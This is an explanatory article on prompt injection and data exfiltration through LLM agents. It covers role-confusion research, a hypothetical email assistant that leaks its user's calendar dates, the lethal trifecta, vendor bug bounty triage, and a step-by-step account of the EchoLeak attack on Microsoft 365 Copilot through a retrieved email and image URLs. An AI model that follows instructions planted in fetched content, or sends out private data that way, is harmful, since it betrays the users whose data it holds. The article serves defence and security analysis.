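# Data theft and malware delivery through the inputs and outputs of large language models

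## How text from a stranger becomes an instruction to an AI system

Attackers can steal data or deliver malware through the text that goes into or comes out of a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. Companies have built LLMs into email clients, search engines, office software and programming tools. In many of these products the model works as an agent, meaning that other software carries out what the model writes, so its output can open files, send messages or run programs. Someone who gets text into such a system may be able to make it send the user's private data to a place the attacker can read. Security researchers call this unauthorised transfer exfiltration. The same route can also deliver malware, which is software that acts against the interests of the computer's owner.

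### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Many of the published cases use prompt injection, a technique that got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, followed an instruction inside a sentence it was supposed to translate, and left the sentence untranslated. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the technique after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. He noted that developers wrote an instruction in advance, joined the user's text to it, and sent the result to the model as a single string. Websites vulnerable to SQL injection join a visitor's text to database commands in much the same way, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command into a form can get the database to run it.

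Developers can reliably prevent this in databases by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In a 2022 post, Willison hoped for something similar in language models. By April 2023 he had added a note saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Goodside's examples show direct prompt injection, in which the person typing tries to override the developer's instructions to the model. That person is often attacking a tool they already use, so many such cases are close to ordinary misuse. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) used the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which a third party places instructions in material that a model later reads on behalf of an innocent user, such as a web page, an email, a document or a code library.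 The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or account, only a reasonable expectation that the victim's assistant will fetch the text.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4-based chatbot, code-completion tools, and applications they had built themselves. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked. The paper also made forecasts that have held up well. It described assistants that read email, look up personal data and send it out with no human involved, and models that recommend malicious links to their users. It also raised the possibility of a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim, spreading through an email client that reads messages and sends the injected text to others.

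### How a model receives its text

A chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers. Hugging Face's introductory lesson *Messages and Special Tokens* describes this as an abstraction of the interface. Software joins all the messages into one prompt before the model receives them. The model's context is everything in front of it when it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and any material the system has fetched.

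The software turns the context into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of these tokens mark the role of each part. The usual roles are system (the developer's directives), user, assistant (the model's own replies) and, in agents, tool (whatever comes back from a search or a file). According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, two models that share the same base can use entirely different markers, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message. Role markers therefore depend on the model's training, whereas an operating system enforces file permissions regardless of what the requesting program has read.

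Developers do train models to rank the roles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level, and the company relies on the model to resolve conflicts by those levels. The model is supposed to treat material from tools as information, never as instructions. But the model learns this ranking in the same way as the rest of its behaviour. In December 2025, David C, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a model there is no "data" and no "instructions", "only ever 'next token'".

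*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well the learned labels hold up by examining models' internal states, the long lists of numbers a model computes for each token. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from those numbers. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on 200 real conversations in each of four models. With the correct markers, text that users had written registered as user text. When the researchers put the same text under tool markers, it should have registered as tool output, but it still scored between 76% and 88% "user", and the "tool" score never passed 20%.

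In a further experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a stranger's request for a private file. The request stayed the same over 1,000 attempts while the text around it varied. Before the model produced any output, the researchers could measure how strongly the request registered as user text. The agent sent the file 2% of the time when this score was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest. The researchers conclude that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, which the attacker controls.

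The study covers four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and leaves larger ones to future work. Newer commercial systems do much better on fixed tests. In August 2026 Willison discussed an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned of its programming agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where software approves the agent's actions in place of the user. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The result is strong, but Willison wanted independent confirmation, and even 720 independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%.

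Real attackers also adjust their text after each failure. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success. Adaptive attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and human participants in a prize competition defeated all twelve. Ye and colleagues argue that defences do better on benchmarks than against adaptive attacks because models resist injections by recognising patterns from training, without keeping track of where a passage came from.

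### One email, from inbox to action

Suppose Maya asks an email assistant to summarise her unread messages. The assistant can read her mail, look at her calendar and send replies. One message is from a house-sitting firm she has never heard of, and it asks whoever handles her mail to reply with the dates she will be away in August.

The message has already crossed one trust boundary, the one between the internet and Maya's mailbox. A trust boundary is a line in a system that data or commands should cross only after a check. Here a spam filter checks the mail, but an email account is meant to accept mail from strangers, and a polite question about dates contains little that the filter would flag.

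Next, the assistant's software fetches the message and adds it to the context, alongside the developer's instructions and Maya's request. The message, which was only something to read in the mailbox, is now part of the text the model uses to determine what to do, and only a tool marker identifies it as coming from outside.

The model may now write a line for the summary saying that a house-sitting firm would like to know Maya's August dates. In that case, the stranger's text has remained data, and Maya can decide for herself. Or the model may write a request to open the calendar. Both are fluent continuations of the context, and the model generates them in the same way.

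If the model writes the calendar request, software outside the model recognises it and executes it under Maya's login. The calendar's access check correctly passes, because Maya is allowed to see her own calendar. Her dates then enter the model's context. The model writes a second request, to send the firm a reply containing the dates. The mail server sends the reply from Maya's address, and the dates leave her account.

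*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks on agents as emergent, meaning that the harm comes from a combination of actions, each of which the system had authorised. In this case, nobody guessed a password or found a bug in the calendar. A security team that examined the calendar lookup or the reply separately would see the assistant working normally.

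### The confused deputy

Part of this problem long predates LLMs. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, let users name a file for debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had come across the billing file's name entered it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

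Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write to the user's files because the user had started it, and to its own directory because Tymshare had given it permission. When it opened a file, it could not specify which permission it was using, and the operating system accepted either. A program is called a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority for a party who lacks that authority. Tymshare first gave the compiler a way to choose between its two authorities, but other programs soon needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write there without handling a file name.

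Maya's assistant fits the general definition because it has the authority to read her calendar, and the house-sitting firm, which does not, benefits from that authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes the attacker in an indirect injection as the effective initiator of an action and the user as the source of its authority. The damage therefore grows with the permissions the agent holds at that moment.

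*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user who gave the command is not. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent, unlike the employee, can open the personnel database. That is close to what happened at Tymshare. Maya's case falls outside this definition because she is allowed to access the calendar and the trouble comes from a third party. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would therefore protect the salaries but would not help Maya.

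The kind of confusion differs too. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data while fetching web pages, describes the classical ambiguity as being about which party the deputy is serving. With an LLM, the ambiguity is instead about what that party wanted. The assistant acts for Maya throughout, but a stranger wrote part of the text from which the model works out what she wants.

Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to LLMs. A compiler writes its files at particular points in its code, and a programmer can attach the right capability to each. An LLM chooses its next action based on its entire context, including the stranger's words, so there is no fixed point at which to attach one. Capabilities can still limit what an agent can reach. David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that some injections will get through and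 to constrain the system's actions with ordinary software. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, still considered prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let a deceived assistant leak data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Maya's assistant meets all three, because it can read her calendar, read the stranger's email and send a reply. Even loading an image from a website counts as external communication, because it sends the website a request that can carry data.

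Data theft requires an assistant that reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate externally. Without untrusted content, the attacker cannot give the assistant instructions, and without private data there is nothing to steal. If the assistant cannot communicate externally, the data stays where it is even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an email assistant. The developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, run it without access to anything sensitive, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

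The first two options would leave Maya with a rather poor email assistant, which helps explain why vendors usually block the route by which data leaves. In June 2025 Willison listed 17 reports of such flaws, going back to April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually in this way. OpenAI took the same approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts the outgoing network requests that could carry data out. As Willison noted, OpenAI does not promise that the setting keeps injected text out of the context or stops it from distorting an answer.

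It is hard to block every route by which data can leave an AI system. Anthropic had limited the page-fetching tool in its Claude chatbot to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. In July 2026 Willison described researcher Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool could also follow links inside pages it had already fetched. This was enough to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic removed the permission. Salesforce's list of trusted image sources still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers from Noma Security registered the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce then corrected the list and restricted the addresses its agent could link to.

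Human approval is a weaker barrier than it looks. In an Anthropic study that Willison reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked through sessions that included one undisguised request for permission to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was arguing for its automatic alternative, which it said would have blocked 89% of those actions, but Meta also warns of users who confirm without looking. Filters that try to recognise injected text also fall short, because they reduce the exposure to untrusted content without removing it. Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

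The trifecta covers data theft but not other kinds of harm. An agent can delete a folder or install a program on a stranger's instruction without reading private data or sending anything out, so blocking external communication leaves both actions possible. Willison acknowledged this gap in November 2025 and welcomed Meta's version, which widens the third condition from communicating externally to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a file, a setting or the software on a computer.

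Meta's rule lets an agent work unsupervised with any two of the three properties. Willison soon reconsidered this part of the rule, adding to *New prompt injection papers* that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to sensitive systems or data. Those two properties can be enough for an attacker to plant software, so the check has to happen when the agent installs or runs something.

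## How vendors tell a security flaw from misuse

AI vendors receive many reports from outsiders who have made a model misbehave. One report may describe a way to read a stranger's email, and another a way to make a chatbot swear. Many vendors run bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws privately. Staff must first triage each report, which means deciding what kind of problem it describes and how urgent it is. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have published triage rules for their AI products. All three distinguish attacks on a user from harmful use by a user, although they word the distinction differently and do not always send the same report to the same team.

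### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft's Security Response Center uses a published severity classification for AI systems as a guide when it rates reports, and also considers how easily someone could exploit the flaw. The classification has two categories of vulnerability. "Inference manipulation" covers inputs that change a model's response without changing the model itself. Examples include prompt injection and small alterations to a valid input, such as an image edited so that a classifier mislabels it. "Inferential information disclosure" covers attacks that query a model through its ordinary interface to infer something about its training data, its design or another user's input. If the attacker gets the same information from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft applies its older, general rules.

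The severity of a prompt injection depends on what it achieves and how much the victim has to do. Microsoft rates it Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction. If the user has to click at least once, the rating drops to Important. Maya, whose assistant sent her August dates to a stranger, never clicked anything in the stranger's message, so Microsoft would probably rate her case Critical.

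For information disclosure, the rating depends mainly on how confidential the information is. Extracting another user's confidential input is rated Important, but the same attack on general or public data is rated Low. Copying a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are confidential is Critical. Working out whether a confidential record was in the training data is Moderate. The attacker must also be able to reach sufficient confidence, which rules out lucky guesses.

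Microsoft explained its reasoning in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* when it introduced the scheme in August 2023. To count as a vulnerability, text inserted into a prompt has to change the model's behaviour substantially, for example by making it perform a completely different task. If only the attacker sees the manipulated response, the report is out of scope. Microsoft still wanted to hear about these attacks, but through the product's feedback channel, like other bugs that don't affect security. Severity rises if other users see the response or are affected by decisions based on it. Both of the current ratings for prompt injection above still require harm to "another user".

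In 2023, Microsoft classified extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability. It now says this is not a vulnerability. Developers working under the current policy should assume that users can read these instructions, and keep passwords and other secrets elsewhere. The 2023 scheme also had a third category, for tampering with a model during training, which the current one lacks.

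Microsoft lists harmful content separately, under headings such as hate speech, election integrity and "Malicious Uses". The last covers output that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed for harmful activity, particularly if the information is not widely available. Microsoft decides only whether to investigate such a report and does not rate its severity. It considers how detailed the response was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the model.

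### What OpenAI and Google pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. The new programme accepts reports of serious safety and abuse problems, even if they are not security vulnerabilities. The first item on its list is third-party prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI therefore classes this attack as a safety problem, while Microsoft rates it as a security vulnerability. The label has little practical effect, because OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage the reports and can move them between programmes. If a user reaches data or features beyond their own permissions, OpenAI wants the report in the Security programme.

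OpenAI requires an injection to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. It does not explain the figure, but a threshold helps rule out flukes, since a model can respond differently each time it receives the same text. It also gives engineers a reliable example to test a fix against.

The 50% threshold, however, is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in ten would still steal data from about a hundred people if the attacker tried it on a thousand. The success rate also depends heavily on wording, as Ye and colleagues found when they varied the text around a single request. A report that fails the test may therefore describe the same weakness as one that passes.

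OpenAI does not pay for reports of general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Its examples of unwanted reports include jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. The company does pay for some jailbreaks in private campaigns, which have covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

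Google has moved towards a similar division over several years. In its first criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools, such as getting a chatbot to give dangerous information that was already online. It handled AI reports within a wider programme on product abuse, and researchers were often unsure what counted. In October 2025 it opened a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, this has eight categories, the most serious being attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security.

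Google's rewards depend on the harm and the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top payment of $20,000 for reporting a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and $15,000 for one that lets an attacker extract sensitive data. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the total to $30,000. Google had paid $890,000 for AI-related reports, including $350,000 through the new programme, when TechRadar published *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

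Some prompt injections qualify for Google's AI bounty program, although SecurityWeek also reported that they are out of scope, along with jailbreaks. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, which include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The exclusion makes sense only for injections that affect nothing but the content of an answer.

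Google asks users to report jailbreaks and other content problems through the feedback function in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that these reports include details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and plan training that changes the whole model. This work can take a long time, and bounty programmes suit it badly because they are designed for prompt payment and a specific fix.

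Narrow rules also save reviewers' time, which has become scarcer. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported in October that Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its programme for open-source software after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The freeze did not apply to Google's AI programme, but a bounty for making a chatbot say something objectionable would attract even more reports, because anyone can do it.

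### Four questions behind the rules

Four questions account for most of the three companies' decisions, though none of the companies presents its rules as a checklist: who supplied the input, whose authority the system used, who was harmed, and whether fixing the system would prevent a repeat. The table applies these questions to four imagined situations.

| Situation | Who supplied the input | Whose authority the system used | Who is harmed | Would a repair stop it? |
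|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains malware code from a chatbot | The user | The user's own | People outside the system | Only in part, because the user can rephrase the request or go elsewhere |
| A user gets a chatbot to reveal the developer's hidden instructions | The user | The user's own | Usually nobody | There is little to repair if the instructions contain no secrets |
| A web page makes an agent send out its user's mail | A stranger | The agent's user's | The agent's user | Yes, if engineers block the route out or restrict the agent's access |
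| A customer gets a shared chatbot to show another customer's record | The customer | The company's | The other customer | Yes, if the chatbot can open only the records of the customer it is serving |

In the malware case, the user was allowed to use the chatbot, which only displayed text on the user's own screen. No data crossed a trust boundary inside the vendor's system. The harm occurs when someone later runs the code against another person's computer. Microsoft would consider a report of this case under "Malicious Uses", and Google would direct it to product feedback. OpenAI would exclude it as a general jailbreak unless the researcher could show a more specific risk.

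Microsoft no longer counts it as a vulnerability when a user gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions, because only that user learns anything. It would be a vulnerability if the developer had put a database password in the instructions, because the user could then get into a system the developer meant to keep closed. Even then, the sensible fix would be to remove the password, since training the model to keep a secret is much less reliable. A leak to the user can also harm the vendor. OpenAI accepts reports of output that reveals proprietary information about how its models reason, even though no other user has lost anything.

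The web page case meets all three vendors' conditions. A stranger supplied the text, the agent used its owner's access to the mailbox, and the owner lost the mail. EchoLeak, in which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data, was a real flaw of this kind. Microsoft still has to consider whether the victim had to click, and OpenAI has to consider how often the attack works.

In the shared chatbot example, an attacker can breach security without a third party's web page or email. The customer types the request directly, as a jailbreaker would, and it might be a polite question about someone else's order. The request succeeds because the company has given the chatbot access to every customer's record and relies on the model to show each customer only their own. This is the narrower kind of confused deputy, like the agent that disclosed everyone's salaries. OpenAI would send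 the report to its Security programme, because the customer has gone beyond their permissions. Under Microsoft's scheme, the attack could count as a prompt injection that takes another user's data. If the other customer had typed the confidential details into the chatbot, the attack could also count as input extraction, which has a lower maximum rating.

The source of the input is not enough to tell a security flaw from misuse. It is a useful clue because people seldom plant text to attack themselves, but a vendor that dismissed every direct prompt as misuse would miss one that leaks a customer record. A vendor could also make the opposite mistake and treat all input from third parties as evidence of a flaw. Under Microsoft's 2023 reasoning, there is no vulnerability if a web page adds irrelevant information to an assistant's context and changes nothing else.

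Vendors therefore cannot classify a piece of text by its wording alone. A sentence that tells a model to disregard its developer might be harmless when a user types it into their own chatbot, but on a web page it might cause a model to send a stranger's mail to an attacker. Triage staff need to know what the model could access and whose data it was handling, which is partly why all three companies ask for evidence of harm.

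### Why the remedies differ

A vendor can often stop an attack on a user by changing software outside the model. For example, engineers can make the customer database check who is asking before it returns a record, or block a mail agent from sending anything to an address its user has not approved. They can also keep the process that reads web pages from accessing the mailbox. These fixes work whatever the attacker writes, and if the vendor hosts the service, one change can protect every user.

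An access check can't fix the malware case, because the user was allowed to ask and the chatbot was allowed to answer. The vendor has to judge what the request is for. It can train the model to refuse, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban people who persist, but all of these methods produce errors. A teacher and a criminal may ask for the same explanation of how a piece of malware works, so a stricter filter will turn away more legitimate users. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction for the company's products generally. A security loophole needs a fix, but the risk of abuse is often inherent in a useful feature, so Google keeps the feature and tries to limit exploitation at scale.

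Account bans would do little to stop indirect injection. The house-sitting firm that wrote to Maya doesn't need an account with the maker of her assistant, and the account that sent the data is Maya's, so banning it would only punish her. Bans are more useful against criminals who use models themselves. If their malware calls public AI services, the vendor can at least cut off the account that pays for the calls.

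A decision about scope determines which team handles a problem, not how harmful it is. Code from a jailbroken model might help someone shut down a hospital's computers, while a successful injection might reveal only the dates one person will be away in August. Yet the injection is more likely to earn a public bounty. Microsoft's ratings cannot be used to compare the two, because Microsoft does not assign a severity to content problems. OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risk suggest that it considers some jailbreaks very serious but wants to study them under narrower terms.

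The fourth question is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Fogel, in the talk that Poireault covered, attributed prompt injection to the architecture of generative AI. If that is right, a vendor can close the route by which an agent leaked some mail but cannot ensure that the model will ignore the next stranger's instructions. The vendor can then treat the same report as describing either a specific flaw (the open route) or another instance of a general weakness it already knows about. That choice can affect whether it pays the researcher and whether it tells its customers.

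### Known issues and undisclosed fixes

Bounty programmes commonly refuse to pay for flaws the vendor already knows about, and Google included this rule in its 2023 criteria for AI products. The rule is fair for ordinary bugs, because a second report of the same bug adds little. It is harder to apply to prompt injection, where new attacks keep exploiting the same weakness. A vendor that applied the rule literally could dismiss almost any new attack as a known issue.

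Some of the bluntest replies of this sort came in a related dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. In January 2026 the security company OX Security told Anthropic that the standard could start programs on a computer without adequate checks. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, collects the responses. Anthropic answered that the behaviour was an explicit part of the design, which it called "a secure default". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, considered it the application author's job to check untrusted input. The post gives the response for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, as "Known issue, no CVE, no fix". A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which companies use to check whether the software they run has known flaws.

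LangChain's position is reasonable because the maker of a shared component cannot know which inputs each application should trust. But OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet. Because so many operators have failed to add the check, a safer default in the shared component would probably protect more people than another reminder to application authors.

In a separate criticism, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid for reports of injection flaws and then did not tell their users. It cites The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. The claim came from the researchers who found the flaws. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits the discovery to the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu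 Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

Researchers studied three agents that work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot Agent. Each agent read text that outsiders could post to a project, and ran in an environment that held API keys or access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. The researchers showed that such text could make the agents disclose those secrets, crossing the boundary between public discussion and private credentials. By the four questions, this is clearly a security flaw, because an outsider supplied the text and the exposed secrets belonged to the project's owner.

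All three companies paid. Guan's write-up, which ThreatCluster reposted, gives Google's payment as $1,337 and lists five researchers whom Google credited. The Alliance describes the amount as undisclosed. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, according to Daily AI Bites' *BROKEN*, a weaker source because it retells news coverage. Microsoft could not reproduce the problem at first but later paid $500.

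Lyons (2026) reported in April, in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Guan told her that he knew some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning that their systems were set to keep using a particular release. These users do not get the fix automatically, and without a CVE or an advisory they may never learn that they need it.

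Anthropic did make one public change. In November 2025, a month after Guan's submission, it added a warning to its documentation that the security review tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks", according to Daily AI Bites. Anthropic thus treated the problem as a limit on how people should use the tool, much as it treated the MCP report. The warning is accurate and useful to new users, but existing users had little reason to reread the documentation.

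A temporary silence is easier to justify, because it gives users time to install a patch before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. For this reason, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details of flaws it finds in other people's software. But an advisory can name the affected versions without giving those details, and the delay achieves little if nobody has told users to update. In this case, about six months passed between Guan's report to Anthropic and the coverage in April.

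Advisories matter less when the vendor runs the service itself, because it can fix the flaw and customers have nothing to install. Microsoft has still published a CVE for a flaw in a service that it hosts exclusively. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the entry, which dates from January. The flaw has a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and is attributed to improper input validation, which could allow an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network. The entry does not identify the flaw as prompt injection, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft handles injections in general. But a company whose data passed through Copilot could at least learn from it that the flaw had existed and check what the assistant had been able to reach.

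## Email that makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations with its email and office software. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use a single email to make Copilot leak an organisation's internal data. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft catalogued it as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

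### How Copilot finds material for an answer

A model cannot answer questions about a company's current projects from its training alone. Copilot therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for material relevant to the question and adds it to the model's context before the model answers. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). It could read anything there that the employee could read.

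Many RAG systems search by meaning. They turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. They do the same with the question and fetch the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, and Ravia assumes this method only for simplicity. But any search that ranks by relevance has the same weakness, because a stranger's email about parental leave can be as relevant to a question on that subject as the company's own handbook.

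The attack works only if Copilot retrieves the email, so the attacker has to guess what the employee will ask about. Aim Labs found a way to make one email match questions on various topics, and Copilot retrieved it in the lab's tests. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it is unclear how often ordinary use would have triggered the leak.

### From the outsider's email to an outgoing request

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who can only send an employee an email containing text and no malicious attachment. The attacker cannot question Copilot, which answers only signed-in employees, and has no accomplice inside the company. The employee only has to use Copilot occasionally for normal work, such as summarising recent messages.

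The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question to which it seems relevant. Copilot then fetches the email together with internal material and adds both to the model's context, which may also hold the earlier conversation and the names of the user and the organisation. The model follows the outsider's instructions in the email, picks out sensitive information from the rest of the context and includes it in its answer.

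At this point the data had reached only the employee's screen. Unlike Maya's assistant, which could reply to the house-sitting firm, Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack depended on how the employee's software displayed the answer.

Web addresses can carry data as well as a location. When someone searches a shop's website, for example, the search words often appear in the address of the results page, and the shop's server can record them. An attacker who gets a model to write private data into an address on the attacker's server will receive that data as soon as anything requests the address. A user has to click a link to request its address, but a browser or email program normally requests an image's address automatically to show the picture. In EchoLeak, the model's answer contained such an image, so displaying the answer sent the data out, and the employee would have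 seen what looked like a broken picture.

Researchers and reporters call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw for this reason. The term is accurate but easy to misread, because the employee still had to ask Copilot something.

As with Maya's calendar, no access check failed, because the employee was allowed to open everything that Copilot opened. Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source led the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. In effect, he describes Copilot as a confused deputy.

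### The four protections

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this general kind and had placed several protections along the route. Aim Labs got past four of them.

The earliest was a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which Microsoft had trained to recognise "cross-prompt injection attacks", its name for indirect prompt injection. It was meant to keep such text from reaching the model. Ravia notes that good collections of real injections are scarce, so developers have few examples for training such a classifier.

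Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers before the user saw them. This was meant to prevent anyone from clicking a dangerous link if the model wrote one.

The third protection was a content security policy, a web page's list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other files. The browser should refuse to load anything from a site not on the list, even if a dangerous image address gets into an answer.

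Copilot names its sources, so an employee who saw an unfamiliar email among the references might have become suspicious. This last defense was the weakest of the four even in principle, because the employee would see the references at about the same time as the data left.

A classifier, like any filter for injected text, will still miss some attacks after more training. But link removal and the content security policy are ordinary software with definite rules, so engineers can find and fix gaps in them. Part of EchoLeak is therefore a conventional web security problem, as Ravia acknowledges by calling it a chain of traditional and AI vulnerabilities.

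All four protections examined what the text looked like or where a request was going. None enforced the rule Ravia considers basic, that an email from outside the organisation should have no influence over data from inside it. He also says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Aim Security sells a product meant to detect scope violations, so it had an interest in presenting the existing protections as inadequate. But judging by its own severity score, Microsoft took the flaw just as seriously.

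### Where the score of 9.3 comes from

Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula for rating software flaws. The catalogue entry that CIRCL reproduces lists all eight components that the formula combines.

The four components that describe how easy the attack is all have the worst possible value. The attacker could work over a network and needed no special conditions, no account and no action by the victim. These values give an exploitability score of 3.9, the maximum.

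Another three describe the damage. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality high because the attacker could read private data. It rated the effect on integrity, which covers unauthorised changes, low, possibly because the attacker could influence Copilot's answer. There was no effect on availability, since Copilot kept working.

The remaining component is scope. It counts as "changed" if a flaw in one part of a system lets an attacker harm something that a different authority controls. Microsoft decided that the scope had changed, which raises the impact score to 4.7 and also multiplies the total by 1.08:

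1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps its own database of vulnerabilities, scored the same flaw at 7.5. It agreed with Microsoft about how easy the attack was and about the loss of confidentiality, but it found no effect on integrity and rated the scope as "unchanged". Its impact score was therefore 3.6, and with no multiplier the total was 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Scope accounts for more of the difference from Microsoft's score than integrity does, since rating the scope as "changed" would alone have raised NIST's score to 8.6.

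The disagreement over scope reflects how poorly CVSS fits an assistant that borrows all of its user's permissions. CVSS suits software in which each program has its own permissions. One can argue that the attack crossed from one authority to another, because the flaw was in Copilot while the stolen material belonged to the mail and file services. One can also argue that it did not, because Copilot already had permission to read the material.

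### The repair and the absence of known victims

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made the first repairs by April 2025 and completed the fix in May, about four months after the flaw was reported. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

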